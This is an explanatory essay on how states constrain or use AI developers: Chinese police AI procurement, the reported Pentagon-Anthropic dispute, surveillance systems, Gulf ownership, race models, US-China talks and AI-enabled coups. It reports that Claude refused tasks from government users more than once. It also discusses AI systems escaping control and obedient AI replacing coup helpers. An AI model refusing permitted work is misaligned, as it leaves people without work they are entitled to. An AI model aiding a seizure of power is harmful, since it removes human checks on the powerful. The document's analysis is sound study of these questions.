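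Buying AI can also let a state be stricter with the companies that supply it. A ministry can require security tests or outside audits in a contract without waiting for a legislature to pass a law, and a supplier that wants the sale will usually agree.

Palantir, an American company that sells software for combining and searching databases, shows how close governments and AI companies can become. The CIA's venture fund was an early investor, and governments provided more than half of Palantir's revenue in 2024. In 2025 the US Army merged dozens of contracts into one agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years, and the immigration agency ICE ordered about $30 million of software to help it find and deport people. Palantir tells critics that its customers own the data and decide how to use it. That is a reasonable description of its contracts, but it leaves the officials who wanted the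 software responsible for noticing its misuse.

### Chinese police and facial recognition

Two studies by economists measured what happens when Chinese police buy AI. Both use a government database of nearly three million procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019. The economists matched these contracts to 7,837 Chinese companies that make facial recognition software and found 28,023 contracts with the police and other public security bodies. They counted each company's new products in the official software register.

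In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) first tested whether police buy more facial recognition technology after unrest. They collected 9,267 protests, demands and threats from news reports and followed each prefecture, a unit of local government below the province, over time. When a prefecture had about 18 more of these events in a quarter (one standard deviation, a measure of how widely a figure varies), police purchases of facial recognition rose by roughly 0.7 of a contract in the next quarter (0.2 standard deviations). Purchases rose mostly after the unrest, not before it.

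Something else, such as a booming local economy, might cause both unrest and spending. The study therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but which the police cannot influence. An algorithm searched 18 weather measures and their combinations for those that predicted local unrest when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. Unrest predicted this way led to even larger purchases, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. The size is uncertain, because the method splits the data at random and the median result over 100 splits was only 0.24.

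The study then tested whether police AI reduces unrest by comparing how prefectures reacted to weather that usually brings unrest. Comparing places with more and less AI would have been misleading, because police buy the most where they expect trouble. Where the police had one standard deviation more AI, the weather's effect on unrest was about a quarter smaller. Where they had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by about half. Cameras without the software made no detectable difference, and neither did AI bought by banks, schools and hospitals.

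This is good evidence that the software helps suppress protest, but it is weaker than the evidence on purchases. The weather was random, but the police chose how much AI to buy, and forces that bought more may also have become harsher in ways the data do not record. Censors may also have kept some protests out of the news, although the economists argue that China generally has not censored local unrest of this kind.

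The contracts helped the companies too. After its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, a company released about ten more products over two years than it otherwise would have, a rise of 49%. About five of them were for commercial customers. Companies also became three times as likely to start exporting.

*Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) traced part of this gain to government data. One police contract in Heilongjiang province required a system that could analyse at least 30 million facial images, far more than most companies could collect themselves. The study compared companies whose first police contract came from a prefecture with many surveillance cameras per person to companies whose first came from a prefecture with few. Both groups had the money and prestige of a police contract, but the first had access to more data. Over three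 years, companies in the first group each released about 1.9 more commercial products than those in the second, an increase equal to 20% of what these companies had produced before their contracts. The companies with more data were older and better funded to begin with, but their output had not been growing faster.

The results suggest a loop in which unrest leads the police to buy AI, the AI reduces later unrest, and the money and data help companies build better products, which the police can then buy. *AI-tocracy* does not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI or that its AI industry depends mainly on repression. It also describes most of the new products as small inventions.

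A government that benefits from this loop has a reason to protect its suppliers, but neither study measured whether regulators treated them more leniently. The results may not apply to frontier models. Police have many pictures of faces, which facial recognition companies need. A language model learns mostly from text and code, and its developer is often limited mainly by computing power, so police data would probably help DeepSeek much less. The studies also don't compare China with a democracy. Military research in the United States produced the internet, so democratic and authoritarian governments alike can strengthen an industry by buying from it.

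### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon tried to use its power as a customer to remove a developer's safety limits. The American military had used Anthropic's Claude models in operations since 2024, according to an order quoted in *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 (AiSeek, *Anthropic Seeks En Banc Review*, 2026), and Google, OpenAI and xAI received similar contracts that summer.

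Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company argued AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose. The dispute was therefore mainly over who should decide which uses to allow.

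Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reconstructs Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon from the court's opinion. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. Around that time an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation abroad. Press reports identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, but a Pentagon memo cited the episode as a sign that the company might disable its software. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the new terms, and Amodei refused.

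President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. According to *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026), the Pentagon usually applies this label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile governments. Anthropic said the label cost it billions of dollars in business.

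Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and they disagreed.

| | District court, San Francisco | Court of appeals, Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law behind the label | A procurement law with a narrower definition of supply chain risk | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Result | For Anthropic | For the Pentagon, by 2 votes to 1 |
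| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | To retaliate for Anthropic's views on AI safety | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Next step | The government plans to appeal | Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin struck down the label and blocked both Trump's ban and the order to contractors. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) described the evidence the government submitted to justify its actions as "slim". Lin did not require the Pentagon to keep buying Claude. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the Pentagon may reject a supplier's terms but may not punish the supplier outside the contract for refusing to change them.

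The appeals court majority in Washington read the 2018 law broadly. The law covers the risk that any person might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work, and Judge Gregory Katsas held that motive is irrelevant. Anthropic said it had no remote switch for turning Claude off. Katsas replied that Anthropic shapes the model's behaviour every time it trains a new version, and that the military cannot use one version forever. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that Claude had also refused tasks from government users more than once.

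Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law targets sabotage and deception, while Anthropic had enforced its restrictions openly. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to hear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the judges will probably agree to hear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided on the request by early December, and the label imposed under the 2018 law remains in force.

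#### Two readings of the dispute

Anthropic's supporters see this as a state punishing a supplier for its safety limits. A customer who dislikes a seller's terms can go to another seller, and the Pentagon had several to choose from. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's deadline. It said it had kept similar limits, but it accepted the "lawful use" language. After criticism, it had to negotiate clearer wording on domestic surveillance. If a developer can lose its business with other companies by refusing a contract term, few developers will refuse one.

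Supporters of the government reply that nobody elected Anthropic, and that a general who has planned an operation around a model cannot ask the developer's permission halfway through. Trump accused the company of trying to "strong-arm" the government by dictating military policy. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues more carefully that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier that can withhold or alter a critical technology creates a danger even if it means no harm. The majority in Washington agreed that weighing these risks was a job for the president and the secretary.

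The government's argument about the contract itself is strong. Voters can remove a president but have no say over Amodei, and a company's good principles may change with its management. The argument is much weaker as a defence of the punishment, because the Pentagon could have kept Claude out of its systems without forbidding a contractor to use it for unrelated work. That wider ban is the part Lin's ruling blocks. At the May hearing, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas worried that the model was "unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "black box". Both descriptions also fit every other frontier model, including those the Pentagon still buys.

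"Any lawful use" also permits a good deal. The Pentagon's main rule on human control of autonomous weapons is a policy directive that the secretary can rewrite. American agencies have also bought people's location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. Anthropic's contract filled gaps that Congress had left in the law. If Congress filled them, the limits would bind every supplier and every secretary, and would not depend on a company's willingness to set them.

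The dispute complicates the idea that a state constrains AI by overpowering its developers, because here the state used its power to loosen a restriction. Anthropic could still sue its largest government customer, win in one court, obtain a published dissent in the other, and stay in business. Alibaba and Didi, by contrast, did not try to challenge their fines in a Chinese court.

### Six systems that governments use

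Most government AI gets far less attention than Claude. Sania and colleagues studied six surveillance and targeting systems and found similar problems in democracies and autocracies. They followed each system through ten stages, from the original idea and the purchase to testing, safeguards and current use. They used audits, procurement notices, leaked screenshots, testimony and investigative journalism, most of which they collected in July and August 2025.

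| System | What it does | How it escaped control | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras (United States) | Record car number plates in more than 6,000 cities | Police gave vague reasons for searches, so audits revealed little | Still expanding |
| Live facial recognition vans (Britain) | Look for suspects in crowds, for 13 police forces | No specific law, and officers judged for themselves what was proportionate | Still expanding |
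| SlimmeCheck (Amsterdam) | Flagged possible welfare fraud | Wrongly flagged foreigners more often in testing | The city shut it down after audits |
| Lavender (Israel) | Recommended people in Gaza as military targets | Analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds checking each target | Reportedly no longer in use |
| IJOP (Xinjiang, China) | Combines data on residents, especially Uyghurs | Simple, arbitrary rules could lead to detention | Still expanding |
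| Sfera (Moscow) | Lets metro passengers pay with their faces | Police used it to find protesters, and the law exempts them | Still expanding |

Private companies sold or helped to build four of the six systems. The Amsterdam and Israeli systems were in-house projects, so these problems can also arise when a government builds its own system.

Centralised systems such as IJOP and Sfera escape oversight because few people outside the executive have the power to object. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data restricts how companies and agencies handle it, but exempts the police and intelligence services. Flock's network is decentralised. Businesses, homeowners' associations and police departments each run their own cameras, own what they record, and share the data informally. Federal agencies have used such arrangements to bypass state laws. Flock cannot reliably detect abuse by its users, and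 no single official could switch the network off, so a citizen with a complaint may not find anyone responsible.

Sania and colleagues looked only for features that enable abuse, and left features that might prevent it, such as courts, newspapers and city councils, for later research. The study could therefore easily understate what democracies do better. Amsterdam may be an example, because it had let outsiders evaluate its system, and that system was the only one that officials are known to have formally dismantled. But one case out of six proves little, and the British and American systems are growing.

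Suppliers sometimes restrict how governments use their technology. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to the Israeli military intelligence unit that developed Lavender, after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Embarrassing press coverage led the company to withdraw services from a democratic ally's army, though the army could still move its data to another company.

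### The exemption for armies and spies in Europe

The European Union's AI Act does not cover the purchases governments are most secretive about. Article 2 exempts AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company runs them.

The EU's AI Act exempts military and national security uses because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and because governments did not want the Commission inspecting their weapons. But if an army lends its surveillance software to the ordinary police, the police must follow the Act. A developer that sells a general-purpose model to the public also keeps its duties for that model, whoever else buys it. For example, France's armed forces ministry announced an agreement with Mistral in January 2026, but Mistral must still follow the rules on its commercial models.

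The Act's requirements for testing, documentation and human oversight do not apply to a version built only for military or intelligence use, though national laws and human rights treaties still do. Each government initially decides what counts as national security, so a government that wants less scrutiny of a system has an incentive to define the term broadly.

Human rights courts can fill part of the gap if governments obey them. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Moscow police had violated the rights of Nikolay Glukhin, a peaceful protester they had tracked down using facial recognition on the metro. Russia had left the court's system by then, and the cameras remained in use after the ruling.

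### Rulers who own AI companies in the Gulf

In the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, members of the ruling families run the main AI companies. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, a brother of the Emirati president, chairs G42, the country's largest AI company, and MGX, an investment fund founded in 2024 by G42 and a state fund. He is also the national security adviser and chairs the council that sets Abu Dhabi's AI policy. In Saudi Arabia, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman is prime minister and chairs the sovereign wealth fund, the fund's AI company, Humain, and the government authority for data and AI.

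Both countries develop models, and a research institute owned by Abu Dhabi's government has released Falcon, a series that anyone can download. But they matter more as investors and as hosts of data centres. MGX has bought stakes in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, and Humain put $3 billion into xAI shortly before xAI merged with SpaceX. G42 is building a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, as much power as several million homes use. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the first gigawatt. Humain has agreed to build a smaller centre in Saudi Arabia for xAI.

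A ruler who owns a developer can easily constrain it. Tahnoon does not need a subpoena to learn what G42 is doing or a court order to stop it. But accountability, as Bovens defines it, requires someone else who can question the ruler and impose consequences. Tahnoon is G42's owner, its main customer, the head of security and the person in charge of AI policy. The Emirati parliament can only advise, the Saudi king appoints the members of the Saudi parliament, and neither country has a free press. Rivals within the ruling family may be the most effective check on such a ruler, but the public would rarely hear about it.

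Democratic governments that own companies have the same reason for leniency as the Gulf rulers, but other people can object when they give in to it. Norway's government owns two-thirds of the oil company Equinor, but a separate agency inspects the company's platforms, and journalists and members of parliament can ask why an inspection failed. The American government, which took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, is also subject to Congress and the courts.

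The main outside check on the Gulf companies is the United States, which controls exports of the chips they need. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. These conditions mostly protect American technology from China and do little to protect Emiratis from surveillance, such as being identified at a protest by G42's software.

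The American government also has interests in the deals. The Emirates promised in 2025 to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2026 that, four days before Trump's inauguration, a company backed by Tahnoon had secretly agreed to buy 49% of the Trump family's cryptocurrency business for $500 million. A few months after the inauguration, the administration agreed to let the Emirates import large numbers of advanced chips. The White House denies any conflict of interest, and nobody has shown that the payment influenced the decision. But the office that is supposed to impose conditions on Tahnoon's companies reports to a president whose family was in business with him.

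Gulf investors hold only minority stakes in the American developers, which do not let them choose what a model will refuse to do, but they can have influence in less direct ways. In 2024 Anthropic turned down Saudi money on national security grounds. A year later Amodei told staff, in a memo that Wired published, that the company would seek investment from the Gulf. He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators, and that investors could gain some soft power over the company because it would hope for more money in later rounds.

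The data centres also give host governments physical power. American companies may run the computers and guard the models on them, but the host controls the buildings, the electricity and the local police. If a ruler demanded access during a crisis, the US government could block further chip exports, but it could not easily recover the chips already installed.

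## Competition between states

A government may be able to constrain its developers and still decide not to, even if it believes the dangers are real, because it fears that a rival will get ahead. Trump said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI, according to the news report *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

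### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams, which could be companies or countries, to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is set by chance between 0 and a maximum, μ. It chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so every precaution slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

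A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards other teams. At e = 0 it does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are n teams and that none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself. If they all choose the same safety level, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in a rival's place is worth s × e to it. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

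se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25. An agreement to take every precaution would double this to 0.5, but either team could then raise its own expected payoff further by secretly cutting its safety a little.

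Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know more. With μ = 1, the chances of disaster are:

| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More enmity between teams always makes the race more dangerous. Adding teams usually does too, except when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high, meaning that skill matters much more than cutting corners. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

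More surprisingly, the teams are safest when they don't know their own or each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak will take more risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will reduce its precautions. When all capabilities are known to every team, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

The percentages are not forecasts, because the model simplifies the competition. In it, no government can regulate the teams, no near misses occur that teams could learn from, and each team decides about safety only once. The model assumes that precautions always slow a team down, although a laboratory whose agents escape may lose more time than it saved by skipping them. It also assumes that every team understands the risk and would suffer equally from a disaster. Leaders who think the danger is exaggerated would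 take fewer precautions than the model predicts. Only the winner can cause a disaster in the model, but in reality a careless runner-up could too.

### The case for leadership by democracies

Some people who take these dangers seriously conclude that democracies should win the race. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would build powerful AI quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and would offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. Amodei hoped even its rivals would eventually prefer those benefits to a contest they could not win.

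Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the military advantage of a country with powerful AI over one three years behind to that of Second World War marines over medieval swordsmen. A lead could also become permanent if each generation of AI helps design the next. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party because China combines advanced AI with an autocratic government and a surveillance state. An AI-enabled dictatorship might be almost impossible to overthrow and might extend its control to other countries.

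Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a similar case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He adds that the United States could stop to solve safety problems if it were two years ahead, but would have to rush through the most dangerous stage of development if it were only two months ahead. He therefore wants American laboratories to protect their secrets much better, and expects the government to take over the work in something like the Manhattan Project.

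Armstrong and colleagues' model supports him on this point, since a leader with a bigger lead takes more precautions. But it also shows how the plan could go wrong. If the leader is 0.3 ahead and its enmity is 0.5, its safety level is 0.6. If denying chips to its rival then increases the lead to 0.4 but raises the leader's enmity to 0.8, its safety level falls to 0.5. Whether chip controls make the race safer therefore depends on how much hostility they create, which nobody has measured.

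Amodei's and Aschenbrenner's arguments could be right, but both men have a financial interest in the subject. Amodei's company, Anthropic, competes with Chinese developers, and Aschenbrenner later founded a fund that invests in AI.

### Objections to a race led by democracies

One objection is that trying to lead weakens oversight at home, because almost any safety rule takes some time and so helps China a little. Trump told Reuters in November that he did not mind guardrails, provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. A developer can use the same argument against an audit. Amodei also wants strict rules, including compulsory tests by outsiders and a government power to block dangerous models. These aims are compatible, but a government can easily adopt his programme for beating China without the testing.

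The plan also assumes that democracies will stay democratic. V-Dem's score for the United States has already fallen sharply. If that decline continued, the coalition might win the race and hand its advantage to the kind of government it had feared. Amodei warns that democracies armed with AI may turn it on their own people, as an immune system can attack the body, and he would ban its use for domestic mass surveillance and propaganda. He would presumably reply to critics that a damaged democracy can still recover through elections, while the Communist Party does not hold elections it could lose.

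*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an essay in the magazine Current Affairs, argues that other countries should judge a state by whether it is aggressive beyond its borders, rather than by whether it is authoritarian, which describes how it treats its own people. On that test, the United States does not look obviously safer than China to the rest of the world. This is a fair criticism of anyone who assumes democracies are peaceful, but it is less convincing as reassurance about China, which has not ruled out taking Taiwan by force. A government's past restraint may also be a poor guide to what it would do with a decisive military advantage.

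In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark rejects the idea that anyone could win a race to build powerful AI. He thinks companies are likely to build AI more capable than people before they know how to control it, in which case it would not matter much which country built it. Much of his disagreement with Amodei is about whether developers will be able to control such systems. Who builds them first matters a great deal if developers can control them, but otherwise a democracy that moves faster only makes the disaster happen sooner.

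Excluding rivals could also make an agreement with them harder. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, points out that a pathogen designed with AI would threaten both members and non-members. A closed coalition cannot inspect laboratories outside it, and countries that had no part in writing the rules have less reason to obey them. The nuclear powers built alliances too, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspection system also included their enemies. Ryan admits that inspections are difficult to arrange. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement for verifying the ban on biological weapons after a decade of work. Amodei is sceptical about most international cooperation on AI, but he thinks it might succeed on biological weapons because dictators do not want bioterrorism either.

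### How China describes the race

Chinese officials say in public that there should be no race. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 opposed drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to hold back other countries' AI. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against disorderly competition and said that nobody can accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. Six months later Premier Li Qiang told a conference in Shanghai that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

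Some Chinese scholars go further than the officials. In March 2024 the computer scientist Andrew Yao and several colleagues met Western researchers in Beijing and signed a statement calling for red lines. One of these was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.

These statements also suit China because it is short of chips, and a rule against exclusive groups would mainly restrict the United States and its allies. China's 2017 plan aims to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its leaders may sincerely fear an accident and still want to win, as Washington does.

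### The pressure in late 2026

The United States has a large lead in computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate compares two sites, so the gap between the countries may be larger or smaller. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

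The gap between the models is much narrower. The best Chinese models that anyone can download are only months behind the American frontier, and American companies have started to depend on them. The Republican chairs of two House committees reported in November that Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor were using Chinese models, which are cheap and easy to customise (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026). The chairs called this a security risk and wanted to keep the models out of federal contract work. If strict American rules delayed American models or made them more expensive, more companies could turn to Chinese ones.

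After Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were using (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He also thought China was probably many years behind in making its own chips. If he is right, the United States should have some time for precautions, though a lead in chips does little to reassure a government whose rival's models are only months behind.

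Governments also have a financial reason not to order developers to stop training new models, because doing so would reduce many people's savings. Nvidia made up about 8% of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, in late 2025. Its quarterly revenue has since doubled to $115.8 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day on the stock market in November.

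AI has so far contributed less to growth than these figures suggest. The economist Jason Furman estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centres has raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, because much of the money is spent on imports. Including the effect of the stock market boom, the gain is about 0.6%. A modest slowdown in AI would probably not cause a recession through these effects, though a sudden crash could do more damage than the estimates imply.

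### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials supported the talks as a way for Washington to learn about China's advances and weaknesses.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, learning that a rival is close behind can make a leader less cautious, which is a reason to be careful about revealing who is ahead. Talks about how to test models or stop an escaped agent make precautions easier to take without revealing this.

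On 20 September, Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to alert each other to AI incidents, and the Americans kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Days later, the two presidents agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while the Chinese government calls it the AI Dialogue, according to the announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

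Bessent said in November that the United States and China expected to exchange methods for testing models before release. They have not committed to slowing AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). By 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). A warning about an escaped agent could save hours only if someone answers it and has the authority to act.

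After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He referred at one point to "any military decisions" and at another to "major" operations. The second wording might allow a drone to choose its own target in a smaller operation. Xiong (2026), in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, quotes Xi's call to keep AI under human control but no such agreement. In 2024, Xi and President Biden had already agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

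Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Both governments are evidently willing to talk about accidents while trying to beat each other. The presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Agreements without the two largest powers

The Paris Call of 9 November has a wider membership but leaves out the countries that matter most. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it along with ten companies. The Next Web reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Signing requires little of a company, so it gives competitors little reassurance that the company will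 slow down.

On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a more demanding agreement, under which laboratories would set limits on how far AI may exceed human ability and would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits would change over time. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text.

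Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. Limiting perplexity would also push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns tasks by trial and error. They could then build a more dangerous model without passing the limit. The companies' willingness to discuss a common measure in public is encouraging, but they have not yet agreed on one.

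American antitrust law makes such agreements risky for the companies. It bars competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, because doing so usually harms customers. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reported that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, found that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

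Their caution is understandable, because companies could use a safety agreement to keep out new competitors. Congress could reduce that danger by writing the limits into law, so that companies would not need a private agreement. The Chinese government could order its developers to observe a common limit, and courts would be unlikely to stop it. This gives an authoritarian state an advantage if its leaders want the limit.

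### Whether anyone would believe the promise

A country that slows down has to believe that its rival is slowing down too. Democracies find it hard to promise anything beyond the next election. The United States joined the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2015 and left it under a new president in 2018, although international inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. A treaty would carry more weight but needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. Neither the AI dialogue nor the agreement on military decisions is a treaty. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts expect the new chip restrictions and changing politics in Washington to test the improved relations between the United States and China.

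Xi faces no election and has no term limit, so his promises could outlast several American presidents. But he could also abandon a promise as abruptly as his government ended its Covid lockdowns, and no Chinese institution could hold him to it.

Secret cheating is the greater worry with an autocracy. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then expanded its biological weapons programme to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme from defectors, starting in 1989. The convention had no inspections, and no Soviet newspaper or parliamentary committee could investigate. A democracy can also run a secret programme, but it has to keep it from reporters, opposition politicians and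 employees who can talk to them.

Foreign inspections can make up for some of this. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, the Soviet Union and the United States inspected each other's bases and destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. The Soviet government was still authoritarian when it signed, but because of the inspections the Americans did not have to trust it. The treaty collapsed in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile.

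A limit on computing power would be easier to verify than the pledge on military decisions or a limit on capabilities. Inspectors could count AI chips, much as they once counted missiles, and measure a data centre's electricity use, but they could not see from outside whether an officer had really approved a drone strike or what an unreleased model could do. The limit on computing power would have to change as methods improved, because a country could stay within it and still pull ahead by using its chips better.

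## How a small group could use AI to seize power

Once a state can inspect, halt or take over any AI developer, someone has to constrain the people who run the state. The same is true of the executives of a developer that no state can stop. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power over a country, including an established democracy. In an AI-enabled coup, AI systems do the work that plotters used to need human supporters for.

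More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but hardly any took place in mature democracies. In a military coup, officers take power by force or the threat of it. In an executive coup, a head of government who lawfully took office removes the checks on their power one by one, as happened in Venezuela. AI might help with both kinds of coup, and it might also allow a company to carry one out.

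### Why plotters need other people

On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. The head of the army's special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag lawmakers out and that he had not obeyed. Yoon denied giving the order. Enough lawmakers got in to vote down martial law within three hours, and the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office four months later.

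Most plots depend on many people like that commander, and any of them may refuse or tell someone. Suppose, using invented figures, that each helper refuses or talks with probability 5%, independently of the others. The chances that a plot holds together are:

100 helpers: 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%

5 helpers: 0.95⁵ ≈ 77%

A plotter who could replace 95 of the 100 people with obedient machines would go from almost certain failure to probable success. The calculation overstates how hard ordinary plots are, because plotters choose people they trust and one refusal does not always stop the rest.

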